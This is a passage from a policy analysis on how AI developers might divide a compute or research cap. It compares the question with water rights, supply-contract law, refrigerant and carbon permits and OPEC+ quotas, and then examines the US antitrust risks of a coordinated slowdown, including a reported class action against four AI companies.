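Imperial has a strong bargaining position because its water right is among the most senior on the river. If there were no deal and the cut were divided by law, Imperial would probably lose no water. Metropolitan wants the deal more and has less protection. It covered Imperial's share in 2019 and may do so again, which preserves the agreement but shows Imperial that it can refuse with little consequence. Developers in a pacing agreement could likewise learn to withhold their share if the one most eager to slow down always made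 up the difference.

The order of promises matters too. Suppose two governments agreed on national limits for capability research, and one promised a cut of 400 units before L and S had settled their shares. S could refuse to cut, knowing that its government would be embarrassed to reopen the treaty and would probably pressure L instead. A chief executive could similarly overpromise if a cloud partner owned the chips and had contracts to honour. Negotiators can avoid this by getting signed commitments from their members first, or agreeing in advance how to divide the total if a member backs out. Getting the signatures first would have slowed California's offer, but it would have exposed the gap before Arizona began to rely on the offer.

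### Where water and compute differ

Water users' legal ranks were fixed long before this shortage, so nobody can improve a 1931 priority by using more water in 2026. AI developers would negotiate their baselines while they could still change them, and no statute, contract or court decree gives any of them a recognised share of the industry's compute. Imperial can take its claim to court, but a developer that asked for seniority because it was first to train very large models would only be making an argument.

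Developers own or rent their chips, so they can refuse a voluntary cut as firmly as Imperial can. But on the Colorado, the 1.25 million acre-feet will be cut whether or not the states agree, and they are bargaining over who bears it. If developers fail to agree on a voluntary limit, nobody has to cut anything, so L is harder to bargain with than California. A government could change this by first setting a total that applies with or without an agreement, and then inviting developers to propose a better division.

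River water is also much easier to measure than compute. Reclamation controls the releases from Hoover Dam and reports each state's use to the acre-foot. Dean and Larsen hope that auditors could keep the error in a developer's compute accounts to about 6%. A 6% error in the Lower Basin's 7.5 million acre-feet would be 450,000 acre-feet, more than California's whole contribution, so the states could hardly tell whether California had kept its promise.

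Water saved in Lake Mead can be used later, minus what evaporates, but unused chip-hours are lost. A regulator could imitate storage by letting developers save unused permits, which might make an early cut easier to accept. The drawback is that a developer could use several years of saved permits for one very large burst of capability research, with better algorithms than it had when it saved them, whereas water withdrawn from the lake in 2030 will irrigate the same kinds of crops as water withdrawn today.

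## Field evidence from supply contracts, emission permits and oil quotas

Unlike Colorado River users, most industries have no inherited order of priority when a limit is imposed, so someone has to set baselines from recent sales, emissions or output while the affected companies argue about which years to count. Sellers of scarce goods, importers of refrigerants, European factories and oil exporters have all gone through this process. Penalties for taking too much ranged from heavy fines to none.

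### A seller that can't fill its orders

When a manufacturer loses part of its supply but still owes goods to all its customers, section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code applies in most of the United States. The Code is a model law that nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods. Under this section, a seller avoids liability if an event has made delivery impracticable and the contract rested on the assumption that no such event would occur. The text published by the New York State Senate also excuses a seller who obeys a government regulation or order in good faith, even if it later turns out to be invalid.

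A seller that can still deliver some goods must divide them among its customers, and may do so in any way that is "fair and reasonable". It may include regular customers who have no current contract, as well as the needs of its own factories. It must also tell each buyer promptly how much to expect. The official commentary adds that, in case of doubt, sellers should favour customers with contracts and give each the same proportion, regardless of the agreed price.

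Courts have given sellers wide discretion over how to divide scarce supplies among customers. During the gasoline shortage of 1973, Atlantic Richfield supplied each dealer according to what it had bought in the same month of 1972. For dealers too new to have a sales history, the company estimated a year's consumption and divided it by twelve. Some dealers ran out in the first week of every month and sued. In *Terry v. Atlantic Richfield*, the court upheld the scheme because the company treated all dealers alike, including stations that its own subsidiaries ran. The scheme wasn't unreasonable just because a different method might have suited the plaintiffs better.

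Judges have been much stricter about self-dealing. In *Roth Steel v. Sharon Steel*, Sharon cut a customer's deliveries while sending steel to a new subsidiary. The subsidiary had no contract and no record as a regular customer, so the court rejected the whole allocation. A cloud company that also trains its own models would face the same temptation in a chip shortage. Google, for example, rents computing power to Anthropic and also supplies Google DeepMind.

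### Westinghouse and the missing uranium

The largest test of section 2-615 involved Westinghouse, which had promised years of uranium fuel at fixed prices to help sell its nuclear reactors. From 1972, it no longer bought enough uranium to cover those promises. Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 9* reports that the market price, which had stayed between $6 and $8 a pound for over a decade, reached $26 by September 1975. That month, Westinghouse told its customers that the price had made full delivery commercially impracticable.

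Westinghouse reportedly had enough uranium for only 19% of its commitments (Hurst, 1976, *Freedom of Contract in an Unstable Economy*). It asked a court to determine each utility's right to that stock. It had already told the Tennessee Valley Authority, the country's largest electricity producer, to expect 18% of the uranium it had contracted for. The Authority sued, arguing that Westinghouse held enough uranium to meet its obligations through 1978.

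The dispute was partly about timing. If a seller has 19 tonnes of uranium and owes 50 tonnes each to two buyers, one this year and the other in eight years, a proportional division gives each buyer 9.5 tonnes. If the seller instead fills orders by date, the first buyer gets all 19, and the seller has eight years to find uranium for the second. The same problem could arise in compute contracts, since one developer may need chips in January while another has no building for them until the following year.

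Judge Robert Merhige, who took over the federal cases, pressed both sides to settle. In February 1976, Westinghouse agreed to distribute the 14.9 million pounds it held or had on order, at contract prices. It remained about 60 million pounds short. In October 1978, Merhige ruled that Westinghouse had failed to show that it deserved to be excused, but added that the utilities weren't entitled to "anything near the full measure" of what they had asked for.

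The sharing rule therefore covered only a fifth of the promised uranium, and private bargaining settled the rest. Power Magazine reports that the Authority valued its settlement of May 1979 at $130 million, while Westinghouse put the cost at $36 million. Some of that gap arose because each side described the deal in its own favor. But Westinghouse also handed over mineral rights next to land where the Authority already had reserves, so the rights were worth more to the Authority than to Westinghouse. AI developers could make similar side payments. A developer with idle chips could compensate a rival with computing time for the rival's customers, and would give up little by doing so while the limit lasted.

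In 1976, a Westinghouse executive told the U.S. Congress that losing on every issue would probably cost the company more than $1 billion. The company reported a net loss of $74 million for 1979, mostly because of its settlements with the utilities. The utilities' legal rights were worth much less than the contracts had promised, but still a substantial amount. The ruling on who was right came 37 months after the first letters. With a similar delay, a one-year limit on AI research would end about two years before the ruling.

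### Who loses when cloud compute runs short

Section 2-615 covers goods, and rented compute is usually a service. A court would therefore look first at the contract and then at the general law of impracticability, perhaps borrowing the section's idea of fair division. The largest contracts between AI developers and cloud companies are mostly confidential, but the standard terms for ordinary cloud customers are public and amount to a priority rule. Amazon Web Services gives priority to customers who paid to reserve capacity. Customers who pay the normal rate may be unable to start another machine, and those who buy spare capacity at a discount can lose it at two minutes' notice.

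When demand jumped at the start of the pandemic in March 2020, Microsoft instead ranked customers by purpose. It announced that new capacity would go first to emergency and health services, critical government functions and people using its Teams software to work from home. It also warned that it might cut back free offers. A government could similarly rank medical or safety work ahead of training runs, but it would have to check what each customer used the capacity for.

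A safety restriction would make rented chips worth less to a developer because it couldn't use them as planned, but it wouldn't make them scarce. The cloud company could still supply the chips, and the developer could still pay for them. Lawyers call this frustration of purpose, and Hurst distinguishes it from cases in which a party can't perform at all. In *Paradine v. Jane* (1647), a tenant owed his rent even though an invading army had occupied the land. In *Krell v. Henry* (1903), a man who had hired a flat to watch a coronation procession didn't have to pay the balance when the procession was called off.

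If a new law forbade a training run, a developer that had already rented chips for it would cite Henry's case. The cloud company would answer that the chips can still serve customers, so the developer has lost only part of their value. If a court agreed with the developer, the cost of the restriction would shift to the cloud company, which no pacing proposal mentions. The developer would have a much weaker argument if it had given up the run under a voluntary pledge, because it would have caused the problem itself. Judges also expect parties to write foreseeable risks into their contracts, so anyone who has signed a compute lease since the July 2026 letter on pacing would find it hard to call a limit unexpected.

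### Refrigerants and the choice of years

The American limit on hydrofluorocarbons is closer to a compute cap, because a regulator had to divide a shrinking total among competing firms. These gases, used in refrigerators and air conditioners, trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. A December 2020 law lowers production and imports in steps, to 90% of a national baseline in 2022, 60% in 2024 and 15% from 2036. Companies need allowances to produce or import the gases. Congress set the national limits but left the Environmental Protection Agency to decide each company's share.

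The agency averaged each company's three highest years between 2011 and 2019 and divided the allowances in proportion to those averages. This lets a company leave out its bad years. It also gives some credit for recent growth, which an earlier base period would not. Suppose an old importer brought in 100 units every year, while a new one began with 20 in 2015 and added 20 each year, reaching 100 in 2019.

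| Years that count | Old importer's baseline | New importer's baseline | New importer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 2011 to 2013 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Best three of 2011 to 2019 | 100 | 80 | 44% |
| 2019 only | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The base period ended before Congress passed the law, so nobody could earn a larger allowance by importing more afterwards. Companies that had grown only recently still objected. IGas, an importer, sued because the agency had left out 2020, which it considered distorted by the pandemic. Another firm, Choice Refrigerants, argued that Congress had given the agency power over the whole market without telling it how to divide the allowances. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected both arguments in August 2025.

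Newcomers without a record could apply to a reserve that held less than 3% of the first year's allowances, which they shared with some specialised users and companies that the agency had overlooked. Newcomers that wanted more could buy allowances from established firms. The agency cancels an extra 5% of the quantity sold in each trade, so a firm that sells 100 units gives up 105, and the national total falls by 5.

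The agency can fine a company that exceeds its share and cancel some of its future allowances, while customs officers stop shipments that arrive without allowances. But in 2023, the same appeals court struck down the agency's ban on disposable gas cylinders and its tracking system that used scannable codes, because Congress had authorised neither. An AI regulator would need a law that clearly permits it to inspect job logs.

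Averaging several years would skew baselines more in AI than it did for refrigerants, because compute grows much faster than refrigerant sales ever did. The faster a developer has grown, the more it loses from averaging. L now uses 640 units of research compute and S uses 160. If L's use had doubled every year, its average over the last three years would be 58% of its present use, or about 373 units. If S's had tripled every year, its average would be 48%, or about 77 units. A proportional division of 180 units would then give L 149 and S 31, whereas a baseline of present use would give S 36.

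### Free permits in the European carbon market

The European Union began its emissions trading system in 2005 with power stations and heavy industry. A company has to hand in one permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, and it can buy and sell permits. At first, national governments gave away nearly all the permits, mostly based on companies' past emissions.

Each EU government drew up its own plan for allocating emission permits, and none wanted its factories to have fewer permits than their competitors abroad. In the spring of 2006, the first verified figures showed that companies had emitted less than their permits allowed. The permit price, which had been about €30, roughly halved within weeks. By the end of 2007 it was close to zero, partly because companies couldn't carry unused permits into 2008. If several governments divided a global compute cap among their own developers,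 they would have the same reason to be generous.

Giving permits away also raised the profits of companies that the system was supposed to burden. Suppose a power station emits one tonne for each megawatt-hour and a one-tonne permit sells for €20. Even a station that got its permit free could sell it for €20 instead of using it, so it needs a higher electricity price to make running worthwhile. If the market price rises by €16 per megawatt-hour, the station earns an extra €16 and has paid nothing for the permit. In the early years, power companies in Germany and the Netherlands passed an estimated 60% to 100% of the permit price on to their customers.

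Free compute permits could have a similar effect if the limit made advanced AI services scarce and their prices rose. At $10 million a permit, 180 permits would be worth $1.8 billion, and a division by past research would hand L four-fifths of that. The sacrifice that L claimed in a negotiation could then be partly or wholly covered by its customers. (An agreement among rivals with this result would also interest the antitrust authorities.)

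From 2013, most power companies had to buy their permits at auction. Factories still got some free, but officials now calculated the number by multiplying a factory's past output by a benchmark for its product, based on the cleanest 10% of European plants. If the benchmark is 0.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of product, a plant that emits 0.7 tonnes gets all the permits it needs for free. One that emits 0.9 tonnes has to buy permits for the other 0.2.

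A benchmark solves the problem of the developer that cut back early and lost part of its share. A factory that cut its emissions in 2005 loses no permits, because its allocation depends on its output rather than its emissions. But AI has no obvious unit of output comparable to a tonne of cement. Permits per model released would encourage small releases, and permits per customer request would reward the companies that already have the most customers.

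The European system has also had to allow for changes in companies' size. Between 2013 and 2020 it reserved 5% of permits for new entrants, and new companies can buy permits at auction on the same terms as old ones. Officials base free permits for 2021 to 2025 on output in 2014 to 2018, and those for 2026 to 2030 on output in 2019 to 2023. The second window keeps the figures fairly recent, but it gave companies that knew about it in advance a reason to produce more in those years.

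After the financial crisis, production fell, leaving about two billion surplus permits and sometimes pushing the price below €5. The EU then began to lower the cap faster, raising the yearly cut from 1.74% of a fixed starting amount to 2.2% in 2021 and 4.3% in 2024. From 2019, a reserve also withdrew surplus permits from the market. The price briefly passed €100 in early 2023. A company that hands in too few permits pays €100, adjusted for inflation, for each uncovered tonne and still has to supply the missing permits.

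Christoph, who uses the system as the model for compute permits, notes that emissions from the sectors it covers have fallen by roughly 47%. That figure includes the effects of recessions, subsidies for wind and solar power, and cheaper gas. The political scientists Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated that the market itself prevented about 1.2 billion tonnes of emissions between 2008 and 2016, or about 3.8% of the EU's total in those years. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the second covers the years of low prices and is a share of emissions from the whole economy. Still, the estimate suggests that even a badly oversupplied market reduced emissions. But repairing the market took 14 years, from the system's launch to the start of the reserve, and AI developers expect to get through their most dangerous stage in much less time.

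### Oil quotas without a court

OPEC+, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries and its allies, limits output to support oil prices. Its members are governments, so no court can enforce a quota against them. Millennium Post's *OPEC+ keeps 2026 oil output unchanged* reports that the group pumped half the world's oil in late 2025 and was holding back about 3.24 million barrels a day, around 3% of world demand.

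Each country's target starts from a baseline, and members have argued about baselines for forty years. In the second half of the 1980s, when the group was considering oil reserves as a basis for quotas, several members raised their reported reserves by a total of about 300 billion barrels without matching discoveries. Many analysts suspect that the quotas were the reason. In 2021, the United Arab Emirates blocked a deal until the others raised its baseline from about 3.2 to 3.5 million barrels a day. Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq and Kuwait also got higher baselines in the settlement, and the five countries' increases totaled about 1.6 million barrels a day.

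Libnanews' *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas* (2026) explains that when everyone takes the same percentage cut, a higher baseline means a higher target, which gives producers a reason to fight over baselines. In the current case of Iraq, a new assessment puts capacity at 4.92 million barrels a day, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«أوبك بلس» يعتمد نتائج مراجعة القدرات الإنتاجية مرجعاً لخطوط الأساس في 2027* (2026). Iraq claims 5.2 million. After a 10% cut, the lower figure would give Iraq a target of 4.43 million barrels a day, almost exactly its present one, and the higher figure would give it 4.68 million. At $60 a barrel, the difference is worth about $5.5 billion a year.

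The group had hoped that outside experts would end such arguments. It agreed in November 2025 to measure each member's maximum sustainable capacity and use the results for quotas from 2027. DeGolyer and MacNaughton, a consulting firm in Dallas, assessed most members. The Straits Times' *OPEC+ braces itself for difficult 2027 oil output talks* (2026) quotes OPEC's secretary-general calling the process "independent and objective". But Asharq Al-Awsat reports that other bodies assessed Russia and Venezuela, and that Iran relied on its own figures.

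On 29 November 2026, ministers accepted the results as the reference for 2027. They also gave dissatisfied members until the end of March to discuss their figures with the consultants, and put off the decision on output until 6 June at the latest. They did not publish the national results or name the members that objected. War damage made the assessment, which was already difficult, even harder because, as the analyst Jorge Leon told AFP, every country with a shortfall can credibly call it temporary.

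Measuring capacity also has the drawback of rewarding members for building more. Larsen and Dean's cap has the same problem, because L can raise its research allowance by buying chips. A baseline of past output avoids this but penalises a country that has just paid for new wells. The Emirates had invested heavily to raise capacity towards 5 million barrels a day but couldn't use much of it under their quota.

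An OPEC+ member that pumps more than its quota is supposed to pump less later to make up for it. If its quota is 100 a month and it pumps 110 for six months, it has to cut 60 and submits a schedule for doing so, perhaps pumping 90 a month for the next six. Officials check reported output against estimates from several outside firms, so members can't simply report the number they want. But there is no fine, and a member that misses its schedule can submit another. Kazakhstan pumped about 1.85 million barrels a day in March 2025 against a quota of under 1.5 million. Its government said it couldn't order the foreign companies running its largest fields to cut back.

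Nairametrics' *OPEC+ keeps November oil production unchanged at 31.01 million bpd* (2026) reports that some members were still cutting output in 2026 to make up for earlier overproduction, which kept actual supply below the headline quotas. Nigeria exceeded its quota for several months that year, and the Nigerian outlet describes this as progress in the country's effort to earn more from oil. According to The Business Times' *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady* (2026), most Gulf members were pumping well below their targets because the Iran war had disrupted exports, so compliance elsewhere is currently weak evidence of discipline.

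The real sanction is Saudi Arabia's ability to flood the market and lower the price for everyone, since it has the most spare capacity. It did so in 2020, after Russia refused further cuts. The resulting price war resembles the race that follows a breach in the repeated-agreement model. Flooding the market punishes members who kept to their quotas along with those who cheated, so it can't be used for small violations.

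Members can also leave, as Angola did at the start of 2024 after the group set its target at 1.11 million barrels a day and Angola insisted on 1.18 million. The Emirates left in May 2026, largely over quotas. Leon observes that every barrel the remaining members withhold now gives the Emirates a chance to sell more, and another analyst expects members with spare capacity to threaten to leave too in order to get higher quotas. A developer that left a voluntary pacing agreement would gain in the same way, and outside evaluators would lose their view of its systems.

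### The four systems compared

| System | Basis for each share | Newcomers | Measurement | Cost of exceeding a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales contracts | Past purchases or contract amounts | Seller may use an estimate | Buyers obtain records by suing | Damages, perhaps years later |
| US refrigerants | Best three years of 2011 to 2019 | Reserve below 3%, or purchase | Company reports and customs checks | Fines and cancelled allowances |
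| EU carbon market | Past output and a benchmark, or auction | Reserve, or purchase at auction | Yearly reports with outside verifiers | About €100 a tonne plus the missing permits |
| OPEC+ | Negotiation, with a capacity review for 2027 | Negotiation, or staying outside | Estimates by outside firms | Lower output later, with no fine |

Baselines were hardest to manipulate when the base years had ended before anyone knew they would count. American refrigerant importers could object to the use of 2011 to 2019 as base years, but they couldn't change what they had imported then. An AI regulator could do the same by using compute figures from before July 2026, but that baseline would soon be out of date. If fleets double every six months, they will be 16 times as large after two years, and a developer's use in early 2026 will be a poor guide to what it needs. The regulator would have to either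 update the baseline and accept some gaming, or auction the permits, which requires no baseline.

Auctions are also the fairest of these methods to newcomers, at least to those with money. A reserve of 3% or 5% is enough only if entrants stay small. An AI company can reach the frontier within a couple of years, as xAI did after its founding in 2023. Such a company would use up a small reserve immediately, and would probably then stay out of any voluntary agreement.

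Outside verification helped in both the oil and carbon systems, but it wasn't enough in either. Europe's early permit allocations were too generous even though the emissions figures were sound, and Kazakhstan exceeded its oil quota even though everyone could see its output. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, visibility helps because a firm that sees a rival cheat can respond. Responding costs the other firms much less when a regulator can fine the cheat than when they have to start a price war.

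Requiring a developer to make up an excess later would be a particularly weak penalty for compute. Suppose L, with its allowance of 150 units under the 15% cap, uses 200 this year and promises to use 50 fewer next year. If its fleet quadruples in the meantime, its allowance rises to 600, and the 50 units it gives up are only a twelfth of that. L would also have finished its research sooner. A sensible rule would set the later reduction as a share of the allowance, here one third, and add something for the time gained.

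### Whether compute can be handled like carbon

Christoph argues that regulators can handle compute as they handle carbon because companies already meter, log and bill it, much as inspectors can measure emissions at the smokestack. Most European plants calculate their emissions from the fuel they burn instead of measuring them at the smokestack, and fuel bills from an independent seller help to confirm the figures. This strengthens the comparison, because cloud bills could similarly help to confirm how much compute a developer uses when it rents its chips. The bills would be less convincing if the cloud company were also the developer's owner or partner.

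Hidden compute is a more serious difficulty, because developers can split up a training run in a way that operators can't split up a power station. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, agrees that nobody can conceal a frontier-scale data centre, because satellites can see the buildings and grid operators can see the power they draw. But new methods let developers train a model across scattered groups of chips. If each chip and its cooling need 1.4 kilowatts, 100,000 chips in one place draw 140 megawatts. Spread over 100 sites, they draw 1.4 megawatts at each, about as much as a hospital. Rahman concludes that rules have to be designed to detect distributed training too.

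Even if a regulator could count every chip-hour, trading would suit carbon permits better than compute permits. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whoever emits it, so the climate is no worse off if one factory sells a permit to another. By contrast, if compute permits are divided proportionally, L has 144 units and S has 36. If L then buys all of S's permits, total compute stays at 180, but L can attempt a larger training run than either company could before. Whether that is more dangerous depends on L's safeguards, which the permit price doesn't reflect. A regulator that allowed trading would probably want to limit how many permits one developer could hold.

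Refrigerant regulators face an easier version of this problem. Gases differ in how much warming they cause, so regulators count a kilogram of HFC-134a as 1,430 kilograms of carbon dioxide and a kilogram of HFC-32 as 675. These weights come from physics and chemistry, so an importer can't lower them with better paperwork, but the risk multipliers proposed for compute permits would depend on evaluators' judgement of each company.

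The same amount of compute also achieves more as researchers find better algorithms. If they halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, next year's 180 units will do the work of 360 today. The regulator would have to lower the cap to 90 to keep the same limit on capability, and to 45 the year after. Europe's emissions cap falls by 4.3% of a fixed amount each year, and even that took long negotiations. Nobody measures algorithmic progress precisely, so developers and regulators would argue over the rate.

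The reply that compute is not itself a harm, which Christoph accepts, therefore has more force against trading than against counting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says training compute appeals to regulators because they have fairly authoritative methods for measuring it, can estimate it before a model exists, and can confirm it with data centre operators. It also finds that training compute predicts risk poorly, because it leaves out how companies distribute models and how people use them. Developers are also shifting compute from training to inference, which makes the figure less informative. The report recommends that compute thresholds, if governments use them at all, serve mainly as a cheap first filter to find companies that deserve a closer look.

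A threshold for deciding which companies to review can be useful even if it is inaccurate, because a harmless company that is wrongly included only goes through an unnecessary review. Quotas need to be accurate, since one that measures the wrong thing takes away part of a company's business and the danger may remain.

The choice of which compute to cap matters as much as the method. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) also proposes tradable allowances, but for energy use and emissions, and its cap covers only inference for consumers. It argues that a limit on all AI computation would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". The pacing proposals have the opposite aim of moving developers' compute out of research and into serving customers. If a government adopted both, a developer that obeyed the research limit would need more inference allowances to use the chips it had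 freed, and might find none for sale.

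## Antitrust law and agreements between rivals to slow down

Dividing the cut is the most legally dangerous part of pacing, because competition law exists largely to stop rivals from deciding together how much each will produce. A private agreement that gave L 150 units of capability research and S 30 would be such a decision. No American court has held OPEC's members liable for their oil quotas, because they are sovereign states, but companies that agreed on quotas would have no such protection.

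### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law since 1890, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. The law firm Holland & Knight, in an analysis of pacing agreements, describes two ways courts decide what is unreasonable. They condemn some conduct per se, meaning without examining its effects. This includes price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up markets and bare agreements to limit output. They judge most other conduct under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

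Whether a court applies the rule of reason or the per se rule often decides the case. A plaintiff usually has to show that the companies had market power and that competition suffered under the rule of reason, but only has to prove the agreement under the per se rule. The Justice Department can also prosecute per se violations as crimes, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual.

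The leading per se case was about sharing a burden. In the 1930s, small American refiners were selling surplus gasoline at very low prices. The major oil companies each bought the surplus of particular small refiners, which they called "dancing partners", to keep it from depressing the market. The companies argued that they were curing ruinous competition and that federal officials knew about the programme, but in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940) the Supreme Court rejected both arguments and upheld their convictions. Amodei has suggested that the government might mediate between AI companies. Under *Socony-Vacuum*, a mediator's approval would not protect the companies unless it was backed by a statute.

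A safety motive probably wouldn't make a pacing agreement legal either. In a 1978 case, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that the engineers couldn't defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already chosen competition.

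No court has ruled on a slowdown meant to prevent a catastrophe. The nearest American case about the pace of innovation is from 1969, when the Justice Department accused the big carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The case was settled without a ruling. AI developers could argue that their agreement is the opposite of the carmakers' because it would give safety work time to catch up. They would still have to explain why each company couldn't slow down on its own.

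Shared safety testing is much easier to defend than an agreement to slow down. Suppose L and S develop a common test for sabotage by AI models and exchange the results. Each learns something about its own model and still decides independently what to train and when to release it. If they also agree to cap their research at 150 and 30 units, neither can respond to the other by doing more research. The law firm Holland & Knight distinguishes a joint promise to slow capability development from joint investment in safety research by companies that set their own timelines.

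The antitrust treatment of a capability checkpoint may depend on its design. A rule that a model must pass certain tests before release resembles a joint product standard, which courts often judge under the rule of reason. A fixed 12-week wait for every developer looks more like a limit on output. Compute disclosures also vary in risk. Publishing audited figures on last quarter's use is fairly easy to defend, but privately exchanging next quarter's training plans would help rivals coordinate even without a formal agreement.

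### Buist v. Anthropic

The first lawsuit came six days after Amodei's September essay. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) in federal court in Northern California. According to Arab 48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026), the plaintiffs want to represent all individual US subscribers who have bought a paid plan for any of these services since 12 September.

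The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition. They claim that paying subscribers get less for their money as a result, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They seek treble damages (three times their loss) and a court order against any joint limits on pace, compute, training or release dates.

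The plaintiffs don't dispute the danger from AI. The order they want would still let each company take its own safety measures. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes them calling the joint plan a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability".

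The plaintiffs' evidence is almost entirely public. Their complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver, Altman's statement two days later that OpenAI needn't wait for one, and a remark the next day by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say this sequence shows that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

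That inference seems weak for Amodei, because a careful company would also ask whether something is lawful. Lehane's remark could matter more. It helps the plaintiffs very little if the three companies were comparing tests, but it could help a lot if they were discussing training schedules.

The plaintiffs must also show an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest a real agreement, not just similar behaviour. Altman said publicly that he agreed on the need for pacing, but neither he nor the others named a quantity, date or share. The gaps in Amodei's plan therefore help the defendants. A plan with a baseline, a division rule and penalties would be more likely to work, but it would also be much stronger evidence against the companies that signed it.

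The latest reported ruling is procedural and doesn't decide whether the four companies agreed to anything. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge had refused to let the company separate itself.

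If the plaintiffs won, each defendant would be liable for the whole trebled amount, and under *Texas Industries v. Radcliff* (1981), one that paid couldn't make the others contribute. Suppose L and S slow down together, and a court finds that this cost ten million subscribers $1 each per month for a year. The loss is $120 million, or $360 million after trebling. If L settles early for $60 million, S is liable for the remaining $300 million, which is 60% of its annual revenue, even if most of the subscribers were L's.

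Antitrust defendants often protect themselves with judgment-sharing agreements, which fix in advance what share of any damages each will pay. Developers could therefore have a valid contract for dividing damages even though their contract for dividing cuts in research was illegal.

### Who wants an exemption

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Altman says the work can begin without an exemption. He may be right about embedded evaluators, since each company can admit them alone, but a speed limit would require an agreement between rivals.

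Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption set off "all of my alarm bells", because the regulation would keep out challengers while the exemption let the incumbents cooperate (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and noted that Trump sets AI policy. But his opinion matters because, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports, he has opened an investigation into several AI companies and is a vice chair of the White House group considering how existing liability laws apply to them.

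Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more welcoming. According to an analysis published by Mondaq, he thinks current law can accommodate coordination on safety and promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concrete concern. His department is reportedly considering new guidance. One model for it is a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyberattacks. The statement covered data such as threat signatures, which reveal little about a company's prices or production plans.

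Two former enforcers also oppose special treatment. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, argues that existing laws deal with dangerous or defective products and contain no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division, says that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that genuine safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

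Woodward and Kanter say that existing law is enough for safety collaboration, but neither has said that rivals may agree on a research cap. Mondaq draws the same boundary, placing vulnerabilities and incident reports on the safer side and training investment, release timing and the pace of innovation close to the line or over it.

For *AI & Antitrust*, published on 17 November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, asked a group of antitrust specialists how the law should treat competing firms that agree safety requires a slower rollout. Most respondents opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One preferred that the government regulate development in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. Another thought a standard-setting body could work within current law. One respondent wanted guidance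 or an exemption for any explicit coordination and feared a slippery slope without it. The Chamber does not name the contributors it quotes or say how many held each view, so the report is better evidence of the arguments than of how opinion is divided among specialists.

One contributor objected that an agency approving a slowdown would have to accept less competition in return for more safety, a trade the Supreme Court arguably forbade in the engineers' case. Guidance can't easily solve this problem, because an agency can promise not to sue but can't overrule the Court. People who want an agreed research cap but reject an exemption are therefore left mainly with limits imposed by the government.

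### Lawful routes

In the commentary *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. The existing routes leave much less room for a joint schedule of cuts.

| Route | Shared safety testing | Schedule of cuts | Remaining legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions | Each company tests alone | Each company sets its own | Plaintiffs may claim a hidden agreement |
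| Business review letter | Yes | Very unlikely | Private plaintiffs and states can sue |
| Research joint venture law | Yes | No | Suits for actual damages |
| Section 708 agreement | If tied to national defence | Possibly | Loss of protection outside its terms |
| New statutory exemption | If Congress includes it | If Congress includes it | Depends on the text |
| Government limit | Yes | Yes | Companies may challenge the rule |

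A company that slows down independently breaks no antitrust law, even if a rival notices and does the same. The company takes a legal risk if its public statements invite the rival to coordinate. In 2006, the FTC accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of using a call with stock analysts to tell its only rival the terms on which it would end a price war. Valassis settled. An executive can safely announce a six-week delay, but saying "we'll wait six weeks if you do" is close to making an offer.

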